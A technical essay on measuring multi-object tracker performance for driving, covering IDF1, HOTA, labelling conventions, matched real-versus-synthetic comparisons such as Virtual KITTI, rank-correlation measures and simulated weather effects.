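Ristani, Solera and colleagues (2016), in *Performance Measures and a Data Set for Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking*, argue that some users care more about how long a tracker identifies the right person than how often it makes a mistake. They imagine airport security following a suspect from the lobby to the gate. One tracker changes the suspect's ID number once, at the checkpoint, and identifies him correctly for 67% of the way. Another switches between two ID numbers seven times but identifies him correctly for 83% of the way. MOTA is higher for the first tracker, although the police would probably catch the suspect with the second.

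Their score, IDF1, pairs each true path with at most one track for the whole recording, choosing the pairs that leave the fewest frames unexplained. Boxes on which a pair agrees are identity true positives (IDTP). All other predicted boxes are identity false positives (IDFP), and all other true boxes are identity false negatives (IDFN):

IDF1 = 2 · IDTP / (2 · IDTP + IDFP + IDFN)

IDF1 can fall when a tracker detects more, because each path can be matched to only one track. Suppose a pedestrian is in view for 100 frames. Tracker X follows her the whole time but gives her a new number after frame 50, while tracker Y loses her for good after frame 50. Both have 50 true positives and 50 false negatives, but X also has 50 false positives because its second track has no path left to match. X therefore scores 0.50 and Y scores 0.67, which is the wrong order for a car approaching the pedestrian.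 MOTA ranks them correctly, with 0.99 for X and 0.50 for Y, but it barely penalizes X for losing her identity.

### HOTA

Luiten and colleagues designed higher order tracking accuracy, or HOTA, to give detection and identity equal weight. It matches boxes frame by frame, as MOTA does, but then weights each correct match by how well the whole track fits the whole path. For a correct match c between a track and an object:

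A(c) = TPA / (TPA + FNA + FPA)

TPA is the number of boxes on which this track and this object match. FNA counts the object's other true boxes, which the tracker either missed or gave to another track. FPA counts the track's other boxes, which lie on other objects or on nothing. The score at one overlap threshold is then:

HOTA = √( sum of A(c) over all correct matches / (correct matches + misses + false alarms) )

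This score is the geometric mean of a detection score and an association score, so a tracker that fails completely at either gets close to zero. The program repeats the calculation for 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and averages the results, so the score also reflects how well the boxes fit. With perfectly fitting boxes, tracker X gets 0.71 and tracker Y gets 0.50.

A(c) depends on the whole recording, including frames after c. A car has to act on its tracker's current output, so a correction two seconds later is no help. For uses such as driving, Luiten and colleagues therefore propose an online version that scores each match using only the frames up to that point.

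### The same score for a flicker and a long loss

The 80 misses in the worked example could be isolated single-frame gaps, eight for each of the 10 objects, or the tracker could lose one pedestrian for 80 frames in a row. MOTA is 0.885 either way. Most trackers can predict across a one-frame gap, so the isolated misses may do no harm. But at 10 frames a second, 80 consecutive misses mean the pedestrian goes untracked for 8 seconds, in which a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 120 metres.

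The other scores don't show the difference either. The table leaves out the false alarms and identity switches, and it applies only if the boxes fit perfectly and every object keeps its number after a gap.

| | 80 isolated misses | One object lost for 80 frames |
|---|---|---|
| MOTA | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| IDF1 | 0.958 | 0.958 |
| HOTA | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| Objects tracked at least 80% of the time | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
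| Number of times a track breaks off | 80 | 1 |
| Longest loss | 1 frame | 80 frames |

HOTA is higher for the long loss, the more dangerous case, because isolated misses lower A(c) for all ten objects, whereas the long loss lowers it only for one object's 20 remaining boxes. Luiten and colleagues also offer a version of HOTA that penalizes broken tracks, but here it widens the gap, giving about 0.53 for the isolated misses and 0.95 for the long loss.

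*Challenges of Ground Truth Evaluation of Multi-Target Tracking* (Milan, Schindler and Roth, 2013) describes the older measures in the fourth and fifth rows. The share of objects tracked at least 80% of the time reflects the long loss, but only as one object among ten. Counting breaks makes the long loss look far better because it ignores how long each break lasts.

### What to report besides the average

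A developer who wants to know about dangerous losses has to measure them directly. Reporting four more measures alongside the average would cover most of what the example leaves out.

**Longest loss** is the longest unbroken run of frames in which an object was visible enough to track but had no matching box. It should be in seconds, so that clips with different frame rates are comparable. The longest loss tends to grow with the amount of video, so ten hours of simulation will usually contain a longer one than ten minutes of real driving, even if the tracker is equally good in both. The number of losses longer than one second, per hour of visible objects, is a fairer comparison.

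**Time to recovery** is how long the tracker takes to get a matching box back on a hidden object after it comes back into view. A separate measurement can cover the time until the object gets its original ID number back, which may never happen. The same method can measure how long the tracker takes to report an object that appears for the first time.

**Errors by distance** matter because MOTA weights every box equally. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 true boxes lie within 20 metres of the car. MOTA is the same whether the tracker's 80 misses are all among the distant boxes or include all 50 nearby ones. How much more a nearby miss should count depends on the driving system that uses the tracks, but the developer can report errors for the two groups separately.

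**Errors by occlusion** show how the miss rate changes as less of the object is visible. A tracker that keeps working until a pedestrian is 80% hidden may still score worse overall than one that starts to fail at 30%, simply because its test clips were more crowded. The error rate for each occlusion level should be reported with the number of boxes behind it, since some levels will have few.

### What only exact truth can measure

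A simulator holds the position of a hidden object at every moment, but an annotator who can't see a woman behind a van has to guess where she is. Annotation software often fills the gap with a straight line between the frames that a person marked by hand. Ristani and colleagues' recordings have more than 2 million frames, for which five people marked nearly 100,000 points over a year and left the rest to interpolation. A Kalman filter that assumes constant velocity makes nearly the same guess. If the woman stopped behind the van and then hurried on, the filter and the label can agree and both be wrong.

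In a simulator, the developer can measure how far the prediction drifts from the true position. When the woman in the earlier example stopped, the prediction ran 40 pixels ahead of her. No tracker could have predicted that she would stop, so it makes little sense to count this as an ordinary miss. But a Kalman filter also estimates how uncertain its prediction is, and the developer can check whether the true position falls within the estimated range. How realistic the result is depends on how realistically the simulated pedestrians behave behind vans.

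*True velocity* is also hard to get from human labels. Bernardin and Stiefelhagen left speed out of their scores. Annotators had marked the people in their meeting-room recordings to an accuracy of 5 to 8 centimetres, while the best system's average error was only 9 centimetres, so part of that error may come from the labels. Small errors in position become large errors in speed. If two positions a tenth of a second apart are each off by 6 centimetres in opposite directions, the speed is off by 1.2 metres per second, close to walking pace. Averaging over more frames reduces the error but blurs the moment when someone stops. The engine records the 3D velocity of every object in every frame, so it can be used to measure how quickly a tracker detects that the car ahead is braking.

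The *degree of visibility* is less exclusive to simulation, since the MOT16 and MOT17 benchmarks of real video also give a visibility level for every object of interest (Dendorfer, Os̆ep and colleagues, 2020). An engine can measure visibility to the pixel by drawing the woman alone, then again with the van in front, and comparing how many of her pixels show. The measurements of recovery time and occlusion errors above rely on this figure.

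### How labelling conventions create a gap

Exact labels also make simulated scores hard to compare with real ones, because human annotators tend to leave a margin around the object. If a car covers 30 by 30 pixels and the annotator leaves a margin of 3 pixels on each side, the label is 36 by 36. A prediction that fits the car perfectly lies wholly inside the label, so the overlap is 900 / 1,296 = 0.69. MOTA with a threshold of 0.5 is still 1, but MOTP falls to 0.69. HOTA falls to 0.68 because the box passes only 13 of its 19 overlap thresholds.

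The same margin reduces overlap more for small objects. The overlap is 0.89 for a car 100 pixels across but only 0.49 for one 14 pixels across, so a perfect prediction of the smaller car counts as both a miss and a false alarm in every frame.

A tracker trained on human labels may score lower in simulation even if the rendering is flawless. It has learned to leave a margin around objects, so its boxes fit the real labels but are too large for the exact ones. The developer might then blame the graphics. Gaidon and colleagues attributed most of the MOTP difference between their real and virtual videos to inconsistent human labels.

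Labels of the same real video can differ just as much. Milan and colleagues scored one tracker's output on one street clip against three sets of human labels and got MOTA scores of 87.1, 68.3 and 70.8. The first set left out partly hidden pedestrians, which explains much of its higher score. The other two included them, but one had much larger boxes. When the researchers scored those two sets against each other, as if one were a tracker's output, MOTA was 65.8 or 67.2 depending on which set served as the truth, lower than the actual tracker's score against either set.

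Scores also vary somewhat with the evaluation software. Milan and colleagues ran three programs on the same output and labels, and got MOTA values of 68.3, 67.6 and 66.0. The programs counted 7, 16 and 2 identity switches, though the second program's developers advise users to count switches by eye.

### Aligning the conventions before comparing scores

The developer should first make sure the human and synthetic labels define boxes the same way. With matched pairs, the developer can measure the typical margin between human and projected boxes for fully visible cars, then add it to the synthetic labels. This corrects the average margin but not the differences between annotators. Both sets of labels must also follow the same rule on whether a box covers the whole object or only its visible part.

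**Minimum size** comes next because it depends on the margin. With a 25-pixel minimum, a car 19 pixels across counts in the real test if its label has a 3-pixel margin on each side, but not in the synthetic test, where the label is exact. When a car is too small to count, the scoring program must discard any prediction that matches it. Otherwise, it would score a correct detection as a false alarm.

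**Ignored regions** are parts of the image where annotators didn't label individual objects, such as a distant row of parked cars. Benchmarks usually don't count detections there. Gaidon and colleagues removed these regions from the real KITTI labels, so a detection there could count as a false alarm even if it was correct. With a matched pair, the developer could instead copy each region into the synthetic frames, because the camera follows the same path.

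An occlusion threshold expresses an annotator's judgment that an object is "largely hidden" as a number. To set it, the developer can look up the exact visibility of the objects that annotators kept and those they left out, then choose the threshold that best separates the two groups. Gaidon and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each video. A single threshold for all videos would be a stricter test, because each extra setting gives the developer another way to hide a difference between the simulator and the real world.

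Real and synthetic video also need the same rule for identities. *MOT16* (2016) gives a new ID to a person who leaves the frame and returns, whereas a game engine keeps the same ID. Unless the IDs are renumbered to match, a tracker that treats the returning person as new would be scored as correct on the real video and wrong on the synthetic one.

The two tests should also use the same evaluation program and frame rate. Luiten and colleagues show that a tracker with a single identity switch scores a MOTA of 0.99 at 40 frames per second and 0.90 at 4, although it behaves identically.

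The developer should set all these rules before anyone sees the scores, because adjusting them afterwards can shrink almost any gap. Some doubt about the right margin or cutoff will remain, so the developer can score the same tracker output under several reasonable versions of the rules and see how much the result changes. If it changes by three points, a three-point difference between simulation and reality may come entirely from the labels.

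## Comparing a tracker on matched real and synthetic scenes

Once the real and synthetic labels follow the same rules, a developer can measure the simulation-to-reality gap by running one tracker on a real recording and on its synthetic copy, then subtracting one score from the other. This matched pair shows the same cars on the same paths from the same camera, so any difference in the scores has to come from the rendering, the labels or mistakes in the copying.

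### The procedure

The developer should settle the first three steps before seeing any scores.

1. Choose the real recordings. They should cover the operating conditions, including the difficult ones, and not just the streets that are easy to model.
2. Build the copies and check them. Laying the synthetic boxes over the real frames reveals a shifted camera or a missing vehicle.
3. Freeze the tracker. The detector, its confidence threshold, the motion filter and the rules for starting and deleting tracks should all be those of the system under test. Any tuning has to use other recordings.
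4. Run the tracker on both videos of each pair and subtract the scores, separately for every metric and every pair.
5. Compare the results object by object.

Each car in the synthetic copy has a counterpart in the real recording, so the tracker's losses can be compared car by car. Suppose a tracker loses 20 of 100 cars in the real videos and 20 of the same 100 in the copies. If the two sets of losses were unrelated, about four cars would be in both by chance. If 16 are in both, the copies predict quite well which cars the tracker will lose, which is evidence for a failure claim. If only four are in both, the loss rates still match, but the copies don't help predict which cars the tracker will lose.

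A small gap between matched scenes is evidence that the simulator's images are realistic, but not that its own traffic moves realistically, because the cars in the copy follow paths recorded in real traffic. The result therefore doesn't cover cars on scripted routes that the developer later puts on the same virtual street.

### What Virtual KITTI found

In 2016, Gaidon and colleagues compared two trackers on the five KITTI recordings they had cloned and on the synthetic clones. The recordings show a crowded city street, an urban road leading to a busy intersection, another intersection filmed by a stationary camera, a forest road with difficult shadows, and a highway. Both trackers used the same car detector, which had been trained on real images. The first, DP-MCF, treats the detections as points in a network and finds the set of paths through them with the lowest total penalty. The second,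 MDP, had learned when to link a detection to a track by training on 12 other real videos.

The table gives the averages over the five scenes, except for identity switches, which are totals.

| | DP-MCF, real | DP-MCF, clone | MDP, real | MDP, clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTA | 81.7% | 82.2% | 85.9% | 86.0% |
| MOTP | 85.7% | 78.9% | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Cars tracked at least 80% of the time | 73.9% | 63.9% | 65.2% | 60.3% |
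| Precision | 96.2% | 98.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% |
| Recall | 88.1% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 87.9% |
| Identity switches | 132 | 107 | 20 | 3 |

The MOTA scores agree closely in every scene, and the largest of the ten differences is 1.5 points. From these scores and the visual similarity of the videos, the researchers concluded that similar causes would probably have similar effects in the real and synthetic worlds. They then used the clones to measure the effects of weather.

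The other rows agree less well. On the clones, DP-MCF's boxes fit the labels almost 7 points worse, and the share of cars it tracks at least 80% of the time is 10 points lower. The researchers attribute these differences mainly to KITTI's inconsistent labels for heavily hidden or cut-off cars. They say the lower recall in the city, forest and highway scenes is due to the many such cars there, and that higher precision generally made up for it.

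That compensation is the reason MOTA barely moved, and it can hide a large change in the kind of error. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true cars that the detector finds, so false alarms per true car equal recall × (1 − precision) / precision. In the city scene, MDP's figures imply the following errors per 100 true cars:

- **Real video:** 7.5 misses and 9.0 false alarms, or 16.5 errors.
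- **Clone:** 14.2 misses and 1.1 false alarms, or 15.3 errors.

MOTA is 81.8% on the real video and 82.8% on the clone, but the clone has almost twice as many misses and an eighth as many false alarms. A driving system that brakes for cars that aren't there would look much safer in the clone than on the street. Missing labels may explain part of the difference in false alarms, since detecting a real but unlabelled car counts as a false alarm.

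MDP's identity switches fall from 20 in the real scenes to 3 in the clones, which hardly affects MOTA. Most of the drop comes from the highway, where the count goes from 14 to 1. These numbers are small, but they suggest that keeping identities may have been easier in the clones, and an average MOTA can't rule that out.

### Settings chosen to make the scores agree

The close MOTA scores are also weaker evidence than they look because of how the researchers chose the trackers' settings. They searched for settings separately for each pair of videos, and the quantity they maximised had this at its core:

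real MOTA + clone MOTA − |real MOTA − clone MOTA|

They also normalised it using differences in the other tracking metrics. The last term penalises the gap the experiment was meant to measure. The whole expression equals twice the lower of the two scores, so the search can't increase it by raising only the higher score.

Suppose the real video produces many false alarms, so a high confidence threshold works better for it, while a low threshold works better for the cleaner synthetic clone.

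| Confidence threshold | Real MOTA | Clone MOTA | Value of the expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 80 | 86 | 160 |
| 0.6 | 84 | 84 | 168 |
| 0.8 | 86 | 80 | 160 |

The search picks 0.6, where there is no gap. A developer who tunes the tracker on real video would choose 0.8, and the score on the clone would then be 6 points too low. Virtual KITTI's half-point difference is therefore a best case. It shows that one group of settings can work well on both videos of a pair, which would be hard if the clones looked nothing like the originals. It doesn't predict the gap for a new scene or for a tracker whose settings are already fixed.

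A fairer test would be to tune the tracker on four of the real videos, then run it with the same settings on the fifth video and its clone. This would be repeated so that each pair is left out once, and no clones would be used for tuning.

Five pairs would still be a small sample. Across the five scenes, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for DP-MCF's average difference runs from −0.6 to 1.6 points. This interval assumes that the scenes are a random sample of the roads of interest and that nobody has tuned the differences towards zero, and neither is true. The videos come from one German city, mostly in sunshine. The comparison covers only cars, since Gaidon and colleagues left pedestrians for later because pedestrians are harder to animate.

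Scores can also differ far more between sets of real videos than they did between these videos and their clones. DP-MCF scored 57% on KITTI's official test videos and 81.7% on the five originals. The tuning and the choice of scenes each explain part of that difference, but how much is due to each is unknown.

### The 2020 replication

Cabon and colleagues repeated the DP-MCF comparison twice with a newer detector. With a late version of the original clones, the average MOTA was 90.1% on both the real videos and the clones. With the re-rendered clones in their Virtual KITTI 2, it was 91.5% on the real videos and 91.2% on the clones.

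They write that for every pair of videos, "there exists a set of DP-MCF parameters" that gives high and similar MOTA scores on both. They conclude that the original finding still applies. That holds if the finding is about what tuning can achieve, but a developer needs to know how the tracker performs with the settings already in the product.

The replication also suggests how much the settings matter, because the same real videos have different scores in the two comparisons. On the real city video, MOTA is 86.3% in one and 89.9% in the other. On the real forest video, the share of cars tracked at least 80% of the time is 47.1% in one and 88.2% in the other. The videos and the type of detector are the same, so the scores probably differ because the researchers tuned the tracker separately for the old and new clones. The real city video's MOTA differs by 3.6 points between the comparisons,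 while no clone differed from its original by more than 0.8.

The new graphics help test whether human labels caused the difference in MOTP. Both sets of clones have the same geometry, so the cars' true boxes are identical. If labels were the whole explanation, MOTP on the clones should not have changed, but it rose from 80.1% to 82.6% on average and from 69.6% to 75.4% in the forest. The new settings probably don't explain the rise, because MOTP on the real videos hardly changed (90.7% and 90.6%). Rendering evidently accounted for some of the original difference, though labels may still account for most of the remaining 8 points.

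### Detectors on the same clones

Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, compared real and synthetic scores without tuning anything to make them agree. In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, they ran small and large versions of YOLOv8, a widely used detector, on the five KITTI videos and their Virtual KITTI 2 clones. Both versions had been trained on a general collection of photographs and used the same low confidence threshold throughout. The study covers only detection, so it provides no evidence on identities. It uses average precision (AP), a standard detection score from 0 to 1.

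| Scene | Small, real | Small, clone | Large, real | Large, clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City street | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Urban road | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Intersection | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Forest road | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Highway | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

In both the real videos and the clones, the forest road is easiest for both detectors and the urban road is hardest. But scores on individual scenes differ by up to 0.15 between the real video and its clone, in both directions, so the differences partly cancel in the averages. The large detector averages 0.68 on the real videos and 0.65 on the clones, although its scores on the city street differ by 0.12.

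Labels also explain part of the gap here. The researchers aligned the two sets mainly by removing synthetic boxes less than 15 pixels wide or high, which left 5,327 labelled vehicles in the cloned city street and 2,898 in the real one. The large detector missed 1,681 vehicles in the clone and 345 in the real video. In the example frames the researchers examined, many misses in the clone were vehicles a person could hardly see, and many false alarms in the real video were vehicles nobody had labelled. The occlusion limits that Gaidon and colleagues set for each video would have removed some of this difference. Neither TNO's gaps nor Virtual KITTI's tuned gaps therefore measure rendering error alone.

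The study also found faults in the clones. The virtual camera seemed to tilt slightly higher than the real one. On the forest road, both sets of labels contain 1,413 vehicles, yet many vehicles in the real video are missing from the clone. One real frame shows at least five cars where its copy shows three. Comparing label counts did not reveal the missing vehicles, which is why the second step of the procedure includes looking at the frames.

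#### Why a significance test isn't enough

Fokkinga and colleagues used an unpaired and a paired test to check whether the average scores differed by more than chance would explain. The unpaired test treats the real and synthetic frames as two separate groups. The paired test first subtracts the scores of corresponding frames, which removes the variation between easy and hard frames and makes small differences easier to detect. For the large detector on the forest road, the difference between 0.86 and 0.88 was significant in the paired test but not in the unpaired one.

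The paired test also showed a significant difference on the urban road, where the large detector's averages both round to 0.50, but that difference is too small to matter in practice. With too few frames, even a large difference may not be statistically significant. Neighbouring video frames are also nearly identical, so several hundred of them provide much less independent evidence than the test assumes.

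A more useful approach is to decide in advance how large a gap would be acceptable, say 2 points, and then check whether the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. The developer should calculate the interval with each recording, not each frame, as one observation. With five recordings, the interval will usually be too wide to fit within the limit, which means the developer needs more pairs.

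#### An intersection in Eindhoven

The TNO team also used Unity to model an intersection in Eindhoven. They labelled 60 real frames in each of four conditions and generated 1,000 synthetic frames per condition, with vehicles placed at random along the lanes. The synthetic frames match the real ones in location and conditions, but none copies a particular real frame.

| Detector and images | Day | Day, rain | Night | Night, rain |
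|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, real | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Small, simulated | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Large, real | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Large, simulated | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

From a dry day to a rainy night, the large detector's score fell by similar amounts in reality (0.18) and in simulation (0.14), but the causes differed. In reality, darkness alone lowered the score by only 0.03, and most of the loss came when rain was added. In simulation, darkness alone lowered it by 0.17, and adding rain raised it slightly. An engineer who relied on the simulation would therefore work on darkness alone instead of the combination of darkness and rain. The exact figures are uncertain because there were few real frames, and some of the difference in scores comes from the simulation's trucks, which the detectors often missed or mistook for cars.

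The researchers hoped to find a check that needs no labels, so they compared how a detector's confidence varied with a vehicle's vertical position in the image, a rough measure of its distance. The curves for real and simulated images differed significantly in seven of ten comparisons on KITTI and in all eight on the Eindhoven set. Similar curves did not guarantee similar AP either, since the small detector's curves were similar on the city street, where AP differed most, at 0.70 and 0.55. The team concluded that researchers still need to find a way to validate a simulation without real data.

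### Measuring whether rankings agree

A developer who only wants to choose between trackers can tolerate a gap between real and synthetic scores if it is about the same for every tracker. Virtual KITTI offers a small test of this. MDP beat DP-MCF in four of the five real scenes and lost on the forest road, and the same tracker won in each scene's synthetic clone. However, the tuning had kept every gap to 1.5 points or less, so the ranking was unlikely to change.

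With more trackers, the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. It compares each tracker's place in the two orders:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a tracker's rank on real scenes and its rank on simulated ones, and n is the number of trackers. The formula assumes no ties. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

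Spearman's correlation doesn't reflect how serious a ranking mistake is. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) to take this into account. The violation for a pair of systems is the difference between their real scores if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and zero otherwise. MMRV is the average, over all systems, of the largest violation involving each one, so lower is better.

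In this invented example, each of two simulators makes one mistake:

| Tracker | Real score | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 75 | 78 |
| B | 69 | 77 | 74 |
| C | 60 | 66 | 55 |
| D | 50 | 58 | 63 |

Simulator 1 puts B ahead of A, and simulator 2 puts D ahead of C. In both cases two trackers are one place out, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The violations are very different:

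- **Simulator 1:** A and B differ by 1 point in reality, so MMRV is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5 points.
- **Simulator 2:** C and D differ by 10 points, so MMRV is (0 + 0 + 10 + 10) / 4 = 5 points.

Choosing B instead of A would hardly matter, and the order of two trackers 1 point apart in the real test might be noise, but choosing D instead of C would be a serious mistake. Li and colleagues also report Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the simulated and real scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. They warn that it can be low for a simulator that ranks every tracker correctly if the relationship isn't linear, and that a little noise can change it greatly when the real scores are close together.

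All three measures depend on which trackers are compared. Adding several very poor trackers that any simulator would rank last raises Spearman's correlation, although the simulator is no better at separating the leading candidates. With few trackers, a simulator can also score well by luck. Five trackers have 120 possible orders, and five of these give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so a simulator that ranked them at random would do that well about 4% of the time.

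### Rankings of point trackers

Published comparisons of many box trackers on matched pairs are hard to find, but research on point tracking offers a rougher check. A point tracker follows chosen spots on a surface, such as a corner of a car door, instead of whole objects. According to *Online Dense Point Tracking with Streaming Memory* (2025), the TAP-Vid benchmark for these trackers includes 30 real videos from the DAVIS collection, more than 1,000 real videos of human actions from Kinetics, and 50 synthetic videos of robotic manipulation from RGB-Stacking. The main score, average Jaccard, measures both how accurately a tracker places visible points and how well it recognises when a point is hidden.

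Ngo, Mirzaei and colleagues (2025), in *DELTAv2*, list scores for ten trackers on all three sets. Spearman's correlation, calculated from their figures, is:

- 0.60 between RGB-Stacking and DAVIS
- 0.21 between RGB-Stacking and Kinetics
- 0.68 between DAVIS and Kinetics

The last figure is the useful baseline because it compares two real sets, and even those rank the trackers differently. The synthetic set predicts the ranking on DAVIS almost as well as another real set does, but it predicts the ranking on Kinetics poorly. With only ten trackers, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to pass the usual 5% significance test, so the difference between 0.60 and 0.68 means little.

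The measured gap between two trackers can also differ between synthetic and real scenes. On the real videos in DAVIS, an older tracker called TAP-Net scores 33.0 in the comparison in *Online Dense Point Tracking with Streaming Memory*, while *Track-On* (2025) reports 65.0 for its own tracker, an improvement of 32 points. On the synthetic RGB-Stacking set, the scores are 53.5 and 71.4, an improvement of 18 points. Track-On ranks higher on both sets, but its lead on the synthetic one is little more than half as large. Synthetic scores are also higher than DAVIS scores by 20.5 points for TAP-Net and 6.4 for Track-On, so no single correction would convert one into the other.

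None of this isolates the effect of rendering, because the sets don't show the same scenes. RGB-Stacking shows a simulated arm stacking geometric objects, and *Track4World* (2026) notes that its many textureless surfaces make tracking particularly hard. Trackers might rank the same on a real video of the same arm and objects. TAP-Vid is also a limited guide to how well trackers follow pedestrians through traffic. *Probing and Leveraging Video Diffusion Transformer Features for Robust Point Tracking* (2025) points out that most TAP-Vid points don't move and that trackers rarely have to find a point again after something has hidden it.

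### Rankings in robot control

Robotics researchers have compared simulated and real rankings more directly, using the same tasks in both, but they studied control rather than tracking. A robot's actions change what its camera captures next, while a tracker's output has no effect on a recorded video. A small control error can therefore grow as the robot moves, and the simulator has to reproduce friction and contact as well as images.

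Li and colleagues found a strong correlation between simulated and real success rates over about 1,500 trials. *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong correlation and a low mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) for its simulator, based on nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated trials with three robot-control models.

A later comparison was less favourable. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five models in three simulators and on a real robot. The REALM simulator did best, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.70, while the other two averaged 0.58 and 0.40. The correlations also varied widely between conditions. The VLA-Arena simulator ranked the five models in the same order as the real tests when the researchers reworded the robot's instructions, but its correlation with the real ranking was zero when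 they changed the lighting or blurred the image. The same could happen with a tracking simulator, so a developer who has checked a ranking in clear weather should check it again in fog.

The real rankings in that study are uncertain. Each model had five real trials per task in each condition, or at most 45 over the nine tasks. At a true success rate of 50%, the standard error with 45 trials is about 7 percentage points, so two similar models could easily change places if the researchers repeated the experiment. Tracking scores from a few real recordings are uncertain for the same reason. A developer can gauge this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing recordings at random from the real set, with repeats allowed, and ranking the trackers each time. If two trackers keep changing places, the real data don't settle which is better, and a simulator that reverses their order isn't necessarily wrong.

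## Testing under weather, light and other changed conditions

After comparing a tracker on matched clear-weather scenes, a developer will usually want to know how much fog, rain or darkness would lower its score. A simulator can replay the same traffic in any weather, so the simulated drop is easy to measure, but it is much harder to find out whether the real conditions would lower the score by the same amount.

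### Changing one condition at a time

In a single-factor test, the developer runs the tracker on a scene, changes one condition, runs the tracker again with the same settings and subtracts the scores. The cars, their paths and the camera are the same in both runs, so the changed condition must have caused the difference.

Gaidon and colleagues did this with their five Virtual KITTI clones. The table gives each tracker's average MOTA on the unchanged clones, then the change in points under each condition.

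| | DP-MCF | MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged clone | 82.2 | 86.0 |
| Overcast | −2.0 | −4.0 |
| Morning light | −2.8 | −5.1 |
| Sunset | −6.8 | −6.3 |
| Rain | −7.8 | −12.0 |
| Fog | −45.2 | −57.4 |
| Camera turned 15° right | −2.9 | −5.9 |
| Camera turned 15° left | −8.1 | −4.5 |

Tracking performance fell in fog almost entirely because the trackers missed more cars. Recall fell by 43.3 points for DP-MCF and 53.9 for MDP, while precision barely changed. The share of cars that DP-MCF tracked at least 80% of the time fell from 63.9% to 8.6%.

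Two of DP-MCF's other scores improved in fog. Its identity switches fell from 21 to 4 per scene, and its boxes fit the labels 4 points better. This is probably because it had lost the distant cars and kept the near ones, which are easier to box and to tell apart, so identity switches alone are a misleading measure of how fog affects tracking.

Fog also reversed the ranking of the two trackers. MDP led DP-MCF by 3.8 points on the unchanged clones, but in fog it scored 28.6 and DP-MCF scored 37.0. Gaidon and colleagues suspect that MDP had adapted too closely to its sunny training videos.

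The two rows for camera angle isolate a single factor less well than other rows, because turning the camera also changes which cars are in view and how large they look.

The score in the fog row depends on which cars were counted. Beyond some distance, a car in dense fog leaves no trace in the image, so no tracker could find it. Gaidon and colleagues list rules for ignoring cars based on size, cropping and occlusion, but not fog. If invisible cars were counted, part of the 45-point loss reflects the limits of any camera rather than a weakness of DP-MCF. Reporting one score for all cars and another for visible cars would separate the two.

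### Why a simulated drop can be wrong

KITTI has no foggy recordings of these five scenes, so nobody knows how much real fog would have lowered the tracking scores. The clones' scores agreed with those of the real videos in clear weather, but that comparison didn't include the fog effect, so it isn't evidence that the effect is realistic. The rain effect left out drops on the lens, which can blur or hide a car for many frames, so real rain could well lower the scores by more than 7.8 or 12.0 points. It could also lower them by less if the simulated rain was too thick.

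Cabon and colleagues provide some evidence of how much the rendering matters. They ran DP-MCF, with a newer detector, on a late version of the original clones and on their own re-rendered versions. The cars and their paths are the same in both.

| MOTA points lost | Original clones | Re-rendered clones |
|---|---|---|
| Overcast | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| Morning light | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| Sunset | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Rain | 29.8 | 16.5 |
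| Fog | 72.8 | 79.6 |

Rain reduced tracking performance almost twice as much in one version as in the other, and the effect of overcast weather nearly disappeared. The researchers warn that the results are hard to compare because they implemented the conditions very differently in the two versions. They also tuned the tracker separately for each. The older rain result probably contains a misprint, because the reported 6.0-point fall in recall is far too small to explain a 29.8-point fall in MOTA when precision barely changed. Even so, two reasonable simulations of rain on the same streets gave very different results, and without a real recording there is no way to tell which is closer to reality.

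"Fog" also covers a wide range of conditions, so a reported drop in tracking performance in fog means little unless the visibility is given too. In a common model of fog, an object at distance d keeps a share e^(−βd) of its contrast, where β is the fog's density. Visibility is roughly the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, or 3/β. A car 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast when visibility is 100 metres, 47% when it is 200 metres, and 86% when it is 1,000 metres, the upper limit of what meteorologists call fog.

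### Comparing the real drop with the simulated one

To check a simulated drop, the developer needs four scores:

D = (real fog − real clear) − (simulated fog − simulated clear)

If D is zero, fog costs the tracker the same in both worlds. A positive D means the simulator exaggerates the cost, and a negative D means it understates it. Here are some invented MOTA scores for one tracker on a real street and in two simulators:

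| | Clear | Fog | Change | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real street | 82 | 62 | −20 | |
| Simulator 1 | 82 | 37 | −45 | +25 |
| Simulator 2 | 88 | 68 | −20 | 0 |

Simulator 1 matches real-world tracking performance exactly in clear weather but is off by 25 points in fog. Simulator 2 overestimates performance by 6 points in both conditions, so its estimate of the drop caused by fog is exactly right.

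D combines the uncertainty of four scores. If each has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the standard error of D is √(4 × 2²) = 4 points, and its 95% interval extends about 8 points either way. A D of 25 would then be clear evidence against the simulator, while a D of 5 could easily be due to chance.

The real half of the calculation has a problem of its own, because the traffic on a foggy day differs from the traffic on a clear one. Cloning both recordings would deal with much of this. The developer copies the clear recording into a clear synthetic scene and the foggy recording into a foggy one, so each copy has the same traffic as its original. Rearranging the formula shows why this works:

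D = (real fog − simulated fog) − (real clear − simulated clear)

Each bracket now compares a recording with its own simulated copy. The developer still has to measure the visibility on the foggy day and set the simulated fog to match.

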